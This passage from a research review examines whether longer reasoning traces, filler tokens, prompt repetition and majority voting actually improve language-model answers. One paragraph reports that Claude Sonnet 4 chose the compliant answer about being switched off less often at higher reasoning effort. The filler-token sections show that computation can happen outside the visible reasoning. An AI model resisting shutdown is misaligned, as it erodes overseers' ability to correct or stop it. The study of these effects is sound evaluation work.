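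The ceiling of 85 accounts for some of this uncertainty. If two experts make independent errors of the same size, a perfect judge's correlation with either expert is the square root of the experts' correlation with each other. Under these assumptions, a ceiling of 0.85 would mean the experts correlate at about 0.72. But experts who make the same mistake also agree, and the calculation counts that agreement as accuracy. A judge who knew the truth might therefore score below 85, and a model could score higher by learning the experts' shared mistakes.

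The ratings are still useful despite these problems. Any careful reader can check the experts' case against the first critique of Aunt Dahlia's argument, and a model that rates that critique 0.9 has made a mistake by any reasonable standard. The researchers found ratings near 0 and 1 easier to justify than those between about 0.2 and 0.8, where they sometimes couldn't explain why the ratings differed. The dataset's best test of whether extra computation helps is to compare critiques that several experts independently rated far apart.

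Cooper and colleagues argue, plausibly, that assessing arguments helps people make progress on philosophical questions, since people usually reach their conclusions by considering arguments. But in LMCA, a model rates critiques one at a time, while reaching a conclusion also requires weighing arguments together. Someone deciding whether to accept utilitarianism has to weigh dozens of them, and a model could rate each one well and still give some too much weight in its verdict.

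## What the length and structure of written reasoning can show

Experts can rate only a small fraction of the arguments that someone might want a model to judge. For the rest, a reader has the model's answer and the reasoning it wrote beforehand, or a summary of that reasoning. It would help if some visible feature of the reasoning, such as its length or the amount of checking in it, indicated whether the answer was right. Researchers have looked for such features mostly in mathematics and science, where they can check the model's answers against an answer key.

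### Chosen and assigned length

Either the model or an experimenter can determine the length of a reasoning trace. A model given the same question five times at the same setting might write 2,000 tokens on one attempt and 6,000 on another. An experimenter can instead assign the length by raising the effort setting, stating a token budget, or appending "Wait" whenever the model starts to end its reasoning. Researchers can check whether long traces are right more often than short ones without controlling length, but they have to assign it to learn whether making a trace longer improves its answer.

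Long reasoning traces can be less accurate than short ones even if the extra length helps, because models write more on harder problems and also get more of them wrong. *Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial* compared trace length with the time people took on the same problems and found a positive correlation on all six of its tasks, ranging from 0.24 to 0.91.

Suppose a model answers 100 easy questions and 100 hard ones.

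| | Short traces | Long traces |
|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 72 of 80 right (90%) | 19 of 20 right (95%) |
| Hard questions | 6 of 20 right (30%) | 28 of 80 right (35%) |
| All questions | 78 of 100 right (78%) | 47 of 100 right (47%) |

Long traces are five points more accurate than short ones on both easy and hard questions, but 31 points less accurate overall, because most of them are about hard questions. Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. Weighting easy and hard questions equally restores the five-point advantage, with 65% accuracy for long traces and 60% for short ones.

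Comparing several traces of the same question removes differences in difficulty between questions, but longer traces can still be less accurate even when the extra tokens help, because a model may write more when it gets stuck. Suppose that on 60% of its attempts at a question, a model quickly finds a good approach, stops after 2,000 tokens and is right 90% of the time. On the other 40%, it gets stuck, continues to 8,000 tokens and is right 30% of the time. If the stuck attempts would have been right only 10% of the time after 2,000 tokens, stopping them there would lower the model's overall accuracy from 66% to 58%.

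Assigning length avoids this problem if the model complies. In *Shorter Reasoning, Earlier Answers?*, Carlon, Ginis and Algaba (2026) gave Qwen3-14B stated token limits ranging from 512 to 16,384. On GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, this 32-fold increase in the limit raised the median trace length only from about 3,740 tokens to 3,925.

### Correct answers are often shorter

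In *Revisiting the Test-Time Scaling of o1-like Models*, Zeng, Cheng and colleagues (2025) sampled five solutions to each question from QwQ, LIMO and several sizes of DeepSeek-R1, without fixing their length, and ranked them from shortest to longest. The longest solutions averaged about twice the length of the shortest, but accuracy differed much less and was not consistently higher for the longer ones. On questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly, its correct solutions were shorter on average than its incorrect ones. This held for every model, on three sets of mathematics problems and on GPQA Diamond.

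We would see this result if longer reasoning did harm, but also if models wrote more when they had trouble solving a problem. Token limits may also contribute, since a solution that reaches the limit is very long and usually wrong. Zeng and colleagues used a limit of 32,000 tokens and found diminishing returns from raising it above 16,000, so the limit is unlikely to explain the whole gap. It could still explain part of the gap for the smallest R1 model, which wrote the longest solutions and had one of the largest gaps.

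The longer solutions also contained more uses of "wait", which suggested that the models were lengthening their work by revising it. To test the effect of extra revision, the researchers took finished solutions to competition problems, deleted the final answers and prompted the models to continue with "Wait" or "Alternatively" 40 times. QwQ and the smallest R1 model became steadily less accurate, while LIMO and two mid-sized R1 models improved at first and then fluctuated. Fewer than 10% of revisions turned a wrong answer into a right one. When the 32-billion-parameter R1 model started with a wrong answer, it kept that answer 72% of the time.

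Carlon and colleagues found that Qwen3-14B also often kept a wrong answer. They gave the model partial reasoning traces that pointed to one. When it had to answer immediately, it recovered in 20% to 30% of cases, depending on the test. When it continued reasoning at length, it recovered in 27% to 38%, but 36% to 56% of the continuations still ended in the original wrong answer.

The forced revisions are better evidence about the effect of length than the ranking is, because the researchers added steps to existing solutions. But they test only one way of adding length, reopening work that the model had treated as finished. A model allowed to write more from the start might use the extra length differently. Three of the five models also improved with the first few revisions, so "shorter is better" would be a poor summary even of these results.

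### Tasks on which longer reasoning hurts

Gema and colleagues studied both assigned and chosen length on the same tasks. To assign length, they combined token budgets with phrases ranging from "don't think" to "ultrathink". To study chosen length, they asked for step-by-step reasoning without mentioning a budget, sampled five responses to each question and ranked them from shortest to longest. The first method also changes the wording of the prompt, and in the second, a response may be long because the model was stuck. A decline in performance that appears under both methods is therefore more convincing than a decline under only one.

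On the fruit-counting questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy also fell when the researchers assigned longer reasoning. When the question contained five irrelevant statements about probability, DeepSeek-R1 was right about 70% of the time in its shortest responses and about 30% in its longest, but its accuracy showed no similar fall when the researchers assigned the length. Perhaps the statements confused R1 on some attempts, and it wrote longer responses on those attempts. When the researchers replaced the statements with irrelevant computer code, increasing the assigned length lowered Claude Opus 4's accuracy to around 80%, raised that of OpenAI's o3 and made little difference to R1's.

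Some of the errors came from mistaking a simple question for a famous problem. One question mentions that in a room of *n* people there is a 50.7% chance that two share a birthday, then asks how many rooms there are. The answer is one. Claude Opus 4 and R1 did worse on such questions when assigned more reasoning, and in their traces they often named the birthday paradox and then applied its mathematics. o3 became more accurate when the researchers added more irrelevant statements. Gema and colleagues suggest that the additions disguised the paradox, so that o3 answered the question it was asked.

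Of the tasks in "Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute", grade prediction comes closest to judgment. A model reads about a student's sleep, study time, stress and other habits, and predicts the student's grade. In the real data, study time had a correlation of 0.73 with grades, while several other features had almost no correlation. With little reasoning, Claude Opus 4's predictions mostly followed study time. When given a larger reasoning budget, the model relied more on sleep and stress and became less accurate. Sleep and stress plausibly affect grades, so a reader might well have found the longer reasoning more thoughtful, even though the model weighed the factors worse.

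Claude 3.7 Sonnet and o3-mini also got worse at predicting grades when assigned more reasoning, but Qwen3-32B improved, and three other models showed no clear trend. Most models also showed no clear trend when they chose the length themselves. When the prompt included eight or sixteen students with their actual grades, Claude Opus 4's predictions tracked study time at every budget. The extra reasoning did harm mainly when the model had nothing to check its theories about students against, which is usually the case with conceptual questions.

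The researchers also used logic puzzles in which a model has to match people with positions, jobs and so on from a list of clues. When the models set their own reasoning length, every model was less accurate in its longer responses. When the length was assigned, R1 became less accurate as it increased, but Claude Opus 4 improved, got worse and then recovered, and o3 improved on the largest puzzles, which were the only ones without distracting clues. Gema and colleagues infer that models are more prone to overthinking when they set their own length. But they also report that the longest traces often contained attempts to resolve contradictions. A solvable puzzle contains no contradictions, so a model that finds one has probably already made a mistake, and that mistake may be why the trace is long.

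One of their questions, about how the model felt about being switched off, has no correct answer. Claude Sonnet 4 chose the compliant option 60% of the time without extended reasoning and 47% of the time with the most. o3 moved slightly the other way, from 72% to 76%, and trends on most of the other safety questions were flat or noisy. The Claude result shows a model's answers changing with the amount of reasoning, which matters to anyone who tests a model's safety only at low effort. But we can't tell from it which answer was better reasoned, or whether either describes a real preference.

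### Are early gains an illusion?

Accuracy often rises and then falls as a model is made to reason at greater length. In *Does Thinking More always Help?*, a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 answered 82.2% of a set of school mathematics problems correctly with its usual reasoning, which averaged 385 tokens. The researchers then appended "Wait" each time the model would have stopped. Accuracy reached 87.3% at an average of 1,100 tokens and fell to 70.3% at nearly 16,000. They call the decline overthinking and argue that the earlier rise was largely an illusion.

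Their argument uses a simple model in which answers are points on a line. The language model's answers follow a bell curve, and so does the reward, which is highest at the correct answer. Let *d* be the distance between the centers of the two curves and let *s*² be the sum of their variances. The average reward is then

(1 / √(2π*s*²)) × exp(−*d*² / 2*s*²)

Suppose the answers are centered three units from the truth and the reward curve has a variance of 1. If the answers also have a variance of 1, nearly all of them are too far away, and the average reward is 0.030. At a variance of 8, more of them land near the truth, and the average reward peaks at 0.081. The peak comes where the two variances add up to the square of the distance. At a variance of 99, most of the answers miss on one side or the other, and the average reward falls to 0.038. The center of the answers stays the same distance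 from the truth throughout, just as a rifle with misaligned sights may hit the target more often if the shots scatter. On this account, appending "Wait" scatters the model's answers more widely, and the early gain comes from more of them landing near the truth by chance.

The scatter account is an ingenious explanation of the curve's shape, but the early gain is still real. Accuracy rose from 82.2% to 87.3% on a test of 1,320 problems scored against a key, which means about 67 more correct answers. The scatter account challenges only the further claim that better reasoning produced them.

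Scatter is also a doubtful explanation for gains on mathematics problems. It helps in the theoretical model because an answer near the truth earns a partial reward, but an answer of 41 earns nothing when the right answer is 42. Scatter also hurts when the language model's typical answer is already right, as it was on most of these problems. If appending "Wait" replaced some answers at random, regardless of whether they were right, accuracy would rise only if more than 82.2% of the replacements were correct, and random alternatives to a mathematical answer are nearly always wrong. To gain five points, the language model had to correct at least 29% of its wrong answers, and more if it spoiled any right ones. Scatter does not explain a process that corrects wrong answers much more readily than it spoils right ones.

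The researchers support their account by showing that entropy, a measure of how unpredictable the answers are, rises as the reasoning gets longer. But they sampled several answers from one fixed trace. This measures how undecided the model is after it finishes reasoning, but not how much its conclusions vary between traces, which is a large part of the variation in the accuracy score. The entropy is also puzzlingly high. On a harder set of problems it rose from 0.02 to 3.0, the entropy of 20 equally likely answers, while 78.3% of the answers were still right. Differences in wording probably account for much of this entropy.

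A better test would sample many complete traces per question at each length and measure how often the most common answer is correct. If longer reasoning only makes the answers more varied, the most common answer should be correct no more often at 1,100 tokens than at 385. If it is correct more often, the longer reasoning has shifted the model toward the correct answer. Added variation is a more plausible explanation for the later decline, when a small model has been told repeatedly to wait after finishing and its answers are becoming erratic.

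### Runs cut off before they answer

High effort can also look harmful when runs are stopped too soon. Suppose a low-effort model always finishes within 4,000 tokens and is right 60% of the time. At high effort, half the runs finish within 4,000 tokens and are right 85% of the time, while the other half need longer and would be right 65% of the time. If every run could finish, high effort would be right 75% of the time, 15 points better than low effort. But if the experimenter stops every run at 4,000 tokens and counts the unfinished ones as wrong, high effort scores 42.5% and looks much worse than low effort. Leaving out the unfinished runs gives a score of 85%, which overstates the benefit because the remaining runs are mostly on easier questions.

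*Budget Boundary Effects in Test-Time Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) measured how large this distortion can be, using a public archive of traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote for 120 competition problems. The researchers replayed the traces to simulate a model making one attempt after another until its budget ran out, with a vote among the finished answers. They compared stopping the model at exactly 4,000 tokens with letting it finish the attempt it was on.

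| Traces | Accuracy, stopped at 4,000 tokens | Accuracy, allowed to finish | Average tokens when allowed to finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low effort | 37.3% | 50.1% | 7,485 |
| High effort | 18.5% | 61.6% | 18,729 |

Low effort leads by 19 points under the first rule and trails by 11 under the second. All of the improvement at high effort came from problems that previously had no answer, so the strict score mostly measured whether the model had finished. Even the 61.6% underestimates what high effort can do, because 32% of the high-effort runs began with an attempt that hit the archive's own limit of 32,768 tokens. Comparing the rows requires some caution because the archive's prompts included an instruction to reason at medium effort alongside the low or high one. Letting high-effort attempts finish, which produced the extra accuracy, used more than four times the nominal budget.

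A user with a deadline might still be right to choose low effort. Carlon and colleagues tried to separate this practical advantage from any difference in the quality of the reasoning. They ran gpt-oss-20b and gpt-oss-120b on the same questions at different effort settings, cut each high-effort trace at the length where the lower-effort one had finished, and made the model choose an answer from what it had written so far. The lower-effort answers were more accurate in all eight comparisons, by 14.5 to 26.3 points.

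Lower effort did better in those figures mainly because it reached its answer sooner, not because concise reasoning is much better reasoning. The comparison stops high effort at a point that favors low effort. When the researchers instead stopped every run at 512 tokens, most of the lower-effort advantage came from questions on which only the lower-effort run had finished. Where neither had finished, the differences were small, went in both directions and were within the margin of error. High effort could also be more accurate when it was allowed to finish.

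When a finished lower-effort run was wrong, it often left almost no probability on the right option. Between 21% and 36% of all the finished answers gave the right option a probability below 1 in 10,000. The finished lower-effort runs did better in seven of the eight comparisons on the Brier score, which limits the penalty for any one answer. The interrupted high-effort runs did better in all eight on logarithmic loss, which grows without limit as the probability of the right option approaches zero.

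But an instruction can also improve the unfinished reasoning itself. Carlon and colleagues told Qwen3-14B to reason concisely and prioritize reaching a usable answer early. When they stopped it at 512 tokens, it scored 63.5% on a mixed academic exam, compared with 59.7% without the instruction. Part of the gain came from runs finishing sooner, but among pairs of runs in which neither had finished, the instruction still raised accuracy by 2.7 points. They recommend reporting four results separately: how many runs finish correctly before the deadline, how good the answer is when a run is stopped, how unfinished runs compare with each other, and how much probability the right answer receives.

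### Failed steps

The structure of a trace might be a better guide to quality than its length. Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025), in *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, collected 16 traces per question from each of ten models, on mathematics competition problems and GPQA Diamond. They compared each trace only with other traces by the same model on the same question. For most of the models, shorter traces led to correct answers more often, as Zeng and colleagues had found, and so did traces with a smaller share of text that checked or restated earlier work. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, however, more checking was associated with more correct answers in mathematics.

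They then had Claude 3.7 Sonnet redraw every trace as a diagram of steps and mark the steps in branches that the model that wrote the trace had abandoned. The failed-step fraction is the share of all steps that are in these branches. Lower fractions were correlated with correct answers in all ten models and on both sets of questions, more consistently than length or checking was.

Feng and colleagues ran two experiments to test whether failed steps cause wrong answers. In the first, they generated 64 traces per problem and picked the one with the lowest fraction of failed steps. On 30 competition problems, this was 5 to 13 percentage points more accurate than picking at random, or about two to four more problems correct. They describe this as causal evidence, but they changed only which finished trace they picked. Selecting for any feature that accompanies correct answers would improve accuracy,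 even if the feature didn't help produce them, so the result doesn't show that reducing failed steps would make a model more accurate.

The second experiment did intervene on the reasoning. The researchers took 240 traces that had ended in a wrong answer and cut each one off at the end of a failed branch. They then compared how the model continued with the branch left in, deleted, or replaced with a short summary.

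| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarized |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first failed branch | 20.9% | 29.4% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1, last failed branch | 9.7% | 23.8% | 22.6% |
| gpt-oss-120b, first failed branch | 28.1% | 36.4% | 29.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b, last failed branch | 16.5% | 27.3% | 25.2% |

Deleting the failed branch raised accuracy by 8 to 14 points. This suggests that the text a model writes while trying an approach can still influence it after it abandons that approach. In three of the four comparisons, the summary worked nearly as well as deletion, so the details of the failed attempt probably lowered accuracy more than the information that it had failed.

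The conclusion is limited, though, because these traces were all chosen for having ended in wrong answers. Almost any passage in them is more likely than usual to contain something misleading, and deleting it takes the model back to a point where less had gone wrong. Deleting an equally long passage that wasn't marked as failed would show how much of the gain comes simply from going back. Failed branches in successful traces may also be useful, because they can rule out approaches that don't work.

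The failed-step fraction is even harder to interpret for questions of judgment, where much of the work is considering ideas and rejecting them. A model assessing the objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument might first suspect that the premise about her beliefs is a moral claim, then drop the idea after realizing that the premise only reports what she believes. The model would reach the right verdict, but its trace would contain a failed branch. If it had instead accepted the objection at once and elaborated on it for eight paragraphs, its failed-step fraction could be zero.

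Length and failed steps are features of the written text, which may not reflect all the computation behind an answer. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* describes a measure taken from inside the model. A language model passes each token through a series of stages called layers. Its prediction settles in the early layers for easy tokens but keeps changing until near the last layer for difficult ones, which the researchers call deep-thinking tokens. The share of these tokens in a response tracked correct answers far more reliably than the response's length did. The researchers also measured this share early in each response and discarded unpromising responses before the model had finished them.

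Unlike a token count, this measure distinguishes a page of routine elaboration from one where the model had difficulty choosing its words. But it needs access to the model's internal states, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. Like the failed-step fraction, it may identify good responses without measuring what makes them good, because a model can have difficulty with an irrelevant consideration.

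### Better references without better-looking reasoning

In *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5*, Mobini, Algaba and Ginis (2026) compared the effect of the assigned effort setting with features of the visible reasoning. They gave GPT-5.5 the title, abstract and publication details of 1,000 scientific papers and asked for 20 relevant references for each, once at low effort and once at high. The model had no search tool. A program then looked for each reference in four bibliographic databases and counted it as verified if the title and authors matched a record closely enough.

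High effort raised the average share of verified references from 78.3% to 84.8%, a gain of 6.5 points with a 95% interval from 5.8 to 7.3. The median summary of the model's reasoning also grew from 74 words to 248. The researchers had a second run of GPT-5.5 score every summary from 1 to 5 on four features: caution about uncertainty, checking that a reference exists, checking its details, and checking that it isn't newer than the paper in question. All four scores were higher at high effort, whether GPT-5.5 or Claude Opus 4.8 did the scoring.

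High effort produced more careful-looking summaries and more real references, but the features that made the summaries look careful don't explain the improvement in references. Within each effort setting, higher-scoring summaries did not consistently come with more verified references, and at the same score, high effort still did better than low effort.

They also don't show that checking is useless. When a paper is obscure, the model may be more cautious and also have fewer real references to offer. Difficulty would then hide a benefit of caution, just as it hid the benefit of length in the example with easy and hard questions. The summaries are also an imperfect record, because a separate step writes them, some responses came without one, and the researchers did not count reasoning tokens. Mobini and colleagues point to a parallel in earlier work on OpenAI's o3-mini. That model solved more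 mathematics problems when it was set to high effort than to lower effort, but within each setting, where the model chose how long to reason, it was less accurate when it used more reasoning tokens.

The study supports a fairly strong correctness claim about whether references exist, because the databases are independent of the model, the sample is large, and every field of research showed a gain. It doesn't show that the gain came from the reasoning in the summaries. The result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that extra computation rarely helps a model recall obscure facts, because the task here didn't fix which facts to recall, and the model could replace a partly recalled reference with a better-known one. The lists did change a good deal. On average, only about a third of each low-effort list was both verified and repeated at high effort, though two runs at the same setting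 would also have differed.

That freedom also makes the gain weak evidence of better judgment. A reference can be real but irrelevant to the paper. The researchers did not score relevance, and they acknowledge that high effort may have shifted the model toward highly cited publications, which are easier to verify. The high-effort summaries did mention seminal works more often. A list of 20 famous papers could be fully verified and still omit the three that a specialist would consider essential. Choosing which papers to include is the part of the task that takes judgment, and measuring it would require specialists to rate the references without knowing which effort setting produced them.

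## Extra computation without extra reasoning in words

GPT-5.5 produced more real references at high effort, but nothing in the summaries of its reasoning explained the gain. One possible explanation is that a longer reasoning trace helps a model in several ways at once. The model does more computation, later tokens can build on the words already written, and the model has more chances to reach the right answer because a long trace often contains several attempts. Any of these could raise a score, and isolating each one requires a different comparison.

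| Explanation of the gain | Comparison that isolates it |
|---|---|
| More computation of any kind | Meaningless filler tokens against an immediate answer |
| The content of the written reasoning | Written reasoning against filler of the same length, or against the same reasoning with a mistake in it |
| More chances to be right | One long trace against a vote among shorter traces with the same total number of tokens |

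### How a model can compute over dots

A row of dots after a question could help a model answer it, even though the dots contain no information about the question. At each layer, a token's internal state can take in information from the tokens before it, but not from those after it. The model can therefore combine parts of the question at the dots' positions and store the results there. When it answers, it can use these results as well as the question.

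Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, describe how this could work on a puzzle called 3SUM. Take the numbers 01, 10, 73 and 27. The model has to decide whether any three of them add up to 00 when it adds each column separately and keeps only the last digit. There are six possible pairs, so six dots are enough:

1. At one layer, each dot adds up one pair. The dot assigned to 10 and 73 gets 83.
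2. At the next layer, each dot looks for a third number that would bring its sum to 00. For 83 that number is 27, which is on the list.
3. At a later layer, the answer position checks whether any dot found a match. One did, so the answer is "true".

All six dots work at the same time. Twelve numbers would need 66 dots, but no more layers.

Dots are much less useful when each step needs the result of the step before. If the model computes a result at layer 20 while processing a dot, later tokens can use that result only from layer 21 upward. In a model with 60 layers, a chain of dependent steps soon runs out of layers, however many dots there are. Writing out the intermediate results removes this limit. When the model writes "83", that token is fed in at the first layer, so the next step can use all 60 layers. A dot can't bring a result back to the first layer, because it is the same token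 whatever the model has computed.

Pfau and colleagues connect this to results in complexity theory. Under standard assumptions, a model of this kind cannot solve some problems in general with any reasonable number of filler tokens, but can solve them with a long enough written trace. One example is working out the result of a long series of swaps. Filler tokens let the model do more computation in parallel, while written reasoning can also let it do more steps in sequence.

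### Removing or corrupting the reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) ran the first careful test of filler in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*. On eight multiple-choice tasks, they replaced the written reasoning of a 175-billion-parameter model with strings of dots, up to the length of the longest reasoning it had written for each question. Accuracy did not rise on any task and fell slightly on two. For this model, the extra computation alone evidently did not explain the gains from written reasoning.

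The researchers also tested whether the content of the reasoning affected the answer. In one experiment, they cut each trace off after every sentence in turn and asked the model for an answer. In another, they replaced a sentence with a mistaken version and let the model continue from there. One question said that 30% of a population owned a television and that 24% of those owners had at least four. The correct answer was 7.2%. When the researchers changed 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model calculated 6%, which was not among the options. It then chose 4.67%, even though the question still gave the correct figure of 24%.

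The table gives results for four of the tasks. The last two columns show roughly how often the answer changed, averaged over the places where the researchers intervened.

| Task | Accuracy, without → with reasoning | Answer changed when reasoning was cut short | Answer changed after a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA (algebra) | 28% → 43% | 44% | 52% |
| LogiQA (logic) | 42% → 43% | 26% | 31% |
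| HellaSwag (completing a text) | 71% → 66% | 12% | 23% |
| ARC Easy (school science) | 96% → 96% | 2% | 7% |

On algebra, the reasoning influenced the answers and improved them. On LogiQA, it changed many answers but made the model only one point more accurate, so it must have replaced nearly as many right answers with wrong ones as the reverse. This kind of test can show that a model uses its written reasoning, but not that the reasoning helps. An unchanged answer after a mistake doesn't prove that the model ignored the text either, because it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it.

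Another problem with cutting a trace short is that it removes words and computation together. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Think Deep, Think Fast*, found that truncating a reasoning model's traces made its answers much worse, and that with extreme truncation it did worse than models not trained to reason. This doesn't show whether the loss of words or the loss of computation caused the drop. Replacing the missing text with filler of the same length would help separate the two. Inserting a mistake is a cleaner test of content because the trace stays about the same length.

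Lanham and colleagues also had a model reword the reasoning without seeing the question. Accuracy stayed about the same, so the benefit didn't depend on information hidden in the exact wording.

### Training a model to use filler

The negative result left open whether models couldn't use filler at all or just hadn't learned to. Pfau and colleagues trained very small models, with 34 million parameters, on 3SUM and a related puzzle. With filler, the models reached 100% accuracy on 3SUM and 94% on the other puzzle. Models trained without filler failed, even though those trained on 3SUM got five times as many training steps. Filler's advantage also grew as the input lists got longer.

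But the models learned to use the dots only when their training included written solutions that split the problem into independent parts, one for each pair. They did not learn to use them from solutions in a more natural style, where later steps depend on earlier ones. Most human reasoning is in that style, so Pfau and colleagues thought the commercial models of the time were unlikely to benefit from filler.

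### Gains in models with no special training

*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) is an early example of filler text improving models' answers. It added spaces, periods, dashes and other filler to multiple-choice questions from general and science exams, and the accuracy of four open models rose by up to 12.4 percentage points. That is the best result from many combinations of model, filler type and length, so it overstates the gain from a typical combination. The larger models gained less.

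In a post for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt then reported gains in leading commercial models on questions that take two or three linked facts to answer. Accuracy on two-step questions rose smoothly as he added filler or repeated the question. According to *Reading Between the Dots* (Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks, 2026), his most striking result was that counting to 300 raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy on three-step questions from 18% to 34%. Greenblatt warns that Gemini may sometimes have done reasoning that the service he used didn't report. He thinks this probably didn't inflate the results much, but the figures for models whose reasoning can be reliably switched off are more trustworthy.

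Brauer and colleagues tested open models so they could examine the models' internals. In one task, a model had to recall two numbers and add them, such as the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 answered 27.3% of 1,500 such questions correctly when it had to reply immediately, and 35.6% with the numbers from 1 to 50 as filler between the question and the answer. DeepSeek V3 gained only three percentage points on the same task, but filler raised its accuracy on small systems of equations from 31.1% to 61.0%.

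Filler placed before the question gave no benefit. This is a valuable control because it adds the same tokens to the prompt, but the computation at those tokens can't use any information from the question. If longer prompts helped in general, filler would probably have helped in both positions.

The researchers also decoded the internal states of the filler tokens. On the atomic-number task, the first number usually appeared early in the filler, the second number later, and the sum in the last layers just before the answer. When the model answered wrongly, the two numbers were usually there but the sum was missing. To test whether the model used these values, the researchers used questions that add a given number to a numerical fact, and replaced the states of the filler dots in one question with those from another. With 100 dots, the model then gave the other question's answer 13% of the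 time.

The gain on equations is consistent with the claim that filler suits parallel work, even though solving them takes several dependent steps, because those steps can fit into the model's 60 layers. For example, if x is 51 and y is 2x − 21, finding 3y − 79 takes only four operations. Brauer and colleagues found that the intermediate values appeared in the same order of layers with filler as without it, but spread over more positions. Filler seems to help the model complete a short chain more reliably, and nothing in the result suggests that it would make a chain of hundreds of steps possible. Models can fail even at short chains. *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024) trained models on invented facts and found that, without written reasoning, they couldn't combine two of them, though they could sometimes combine an invented fact with a real one.

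### How reliable are filler gains?

In a broader survey, *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026) tested 13 recent models on 1,000 problems per task and found that the effect of filler depends heavily on the model, the task and the type of filler. Counting to 100 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45.8% to 57.0% on multi-step arithmetic and from 71.8% to 81.8% on multiplication. DeepSeek V3.2 gained 7.3 points on multiplication and nothing on arithmetic, and GLM-5 gained on neither. Written reasoning produced much larger gains on the same problems.

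The largest gain in the survey, Claude Opus 4.6's rise from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, is also the least trustworthy. The model's interface doesn't let experimenters insert filler into its reply, and Baherwani and colleagues warn that the results may suffer from selection effects. The published margins of error suggest that the higher figure comes from only about 80 answers. If those were mostly answers to easier problems, accuracy would have risen even if the filler had no effect.

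In their multiplication experiments with Qwen3-235B, the fillers that lowered accuracy most when the prompt contained no worked examples helped most when it contained ten, and vice versa. Testing one filler in one prompt format could therefore have suggested either that filler helps or that it hurts. In another model, using lists of animals or colors as filler reduced accuracy to almost zero because the model abandoned the required format and wrote long replies.

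A real gain from filler may not come from extra work on the question. In one setup, Baherwani and colleagues blocked the filler tokens from attending to any earlier tokens, and Qwen3-235B still multiplied more accurately with filler than without it. Those filler tokens cannot have stored intermediate results, so they must have changed the model's processing in some other way. Brauer and colleagues have much better evidence of hidden computation, but on other tasks and models. Gains from filler may therefore have different causes.

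### Repeating the question

Repeating the prompt also adds computation, but the added text is meaningful. A model processes text from left to right, so when answer options come before a question, it processes the options without the question as context. A second copy lets it process every word with the whole prompt as context.

Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025), in *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, tested seven commercial models told not to reason. Repeating the prompt significantly improved accuracy in 47 of 70 tests and never significantly lowered it. The significance threshold was lenient enough for chance to produce a few false results in 70 tests, but not 47 in the same direction. The largest gain was Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's improvement from 21% to 97% on a task that asks for the 25th name in a list of 50.

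They also padded the prompt with periods to the same length, which did not help, so the benefit in these tests came from the repeated content and not just from the extra tokens. This result doesn't contradict the later gains from filler, because the models dated from early 2025 or before and the prompt told them to ignore the periods. Brauer and colleagues gave their models five worked examples containing filler, which may have shown them how to use it.

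Repeating part or all of the prompt doesn't always help, even when the model can't reason in writing. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) repeated only the question, not the accompanying passage, and found no effect on three sets of reading and factual questions. When Leviathan and colleagues told models to think step by step, repeating the prompt made little difference (five significant gains and one loss in 28 tests). They point out that reasoning often begins by restating the question, so some of the benefit of written reasoning may come from rereading the question.

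### What a gain over an immediate answer now shows

Now that filler appears to help, a researcher can no longer safely attribute the whole gain from written reasoning over an immediate answer to the reasoning itself. Suppose a model scores 50% when it answers immediately, 58% after filler as long as its usual trace, and 75% after written reasoning. Of the 25-point gain, only the 17 points beyond the filler score clearly depend on having words in the trace. The other eight might have come from extra computation.

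The gains from written reasoning might also have come from the words. Filler tests show what a model can do without written reasoning, but when the model does write, the text may provide the same help in another way, so the two effects may not be additive. A filler test that shows no gain is also inconclusive, because a different filler might have worked. Trying many fillers and reporting only the best can exaggerate the gain, since some will do well by chance. A fair test would choose the filler on one set of questions and measure its effect on another.

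*Thinking to recall* (Gekhman and Herzig, 2026) found that reasoning helps models remember simple facts in two ways. The models use the extra tokens for hidden computation, and they write down related facts that make the right answer easier to recall.

The same uncertainty applies to judgments about philosophical arguments. In the judge-training study based on Cooper and colleagues' dataset, written reasoning reduced Claude Opus 4.8's ranking error by 23% compared with immediate ratings. The study had no filler condition, so computation alone could explain some of that improvement. The filler experiments described here used arithmetic, factual questions, puzzles and exams, and none asked a model to assess an argument. Filler may help less with arguments, because the steps in assessing one can depend on each other. To assess the objection to Aunt Dahlia's argument, for example, a model has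 to work out what the first premise asserts, then whether that contains a moral claim, and then whether the objection succeeds. A strong model might still manage so few steps without writing.

### Majority voting

Filler tokens can't test whether a long trace helps by giving the model more chances to reach the right answer. That requires matched computation, where two methods use the same number of tokens in different ways, usually one long trace and a majority vote among several shorter ones.

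Suppose a model is right 60% of the time on questions with two possible answers, and its errors are independent. A vote among three attempts is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

0.6³ + 3 × 0.6² × 0.4 = 0.216 + 0.432 = 0.648

A majority vote over three attempts raises accuracy from 60% to 64.8%, although no single attempt reasons any better. If each attempt uses 2,000 tokens, the vote uses 6,000. One trace of 6,000 tokens that scored 64% would beat a single short trace by four percentage points, but voting would have done slightly better with the same number of tokens. The long trace therefore has to score above 64.8% to show that continuing one line of reasoning has a special benefit.

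The calculation assumes that every question is equally hard for the model, which is rarely true. Suppose the model is right 90% of the time on half the questions and 30% on the other half, which still averages 60%. Voting raises accuracy to 97.2% on the easier half but lowers it to 21.6% on the harder half. The overall figure is 59.4%, slightly worse than a single attempt. Voting makes the model's most likely answer to a question even more likely to be chosen, whether or not it is right. It works better when there are many possible wrong answers, because mistaken votes tend to split among them.

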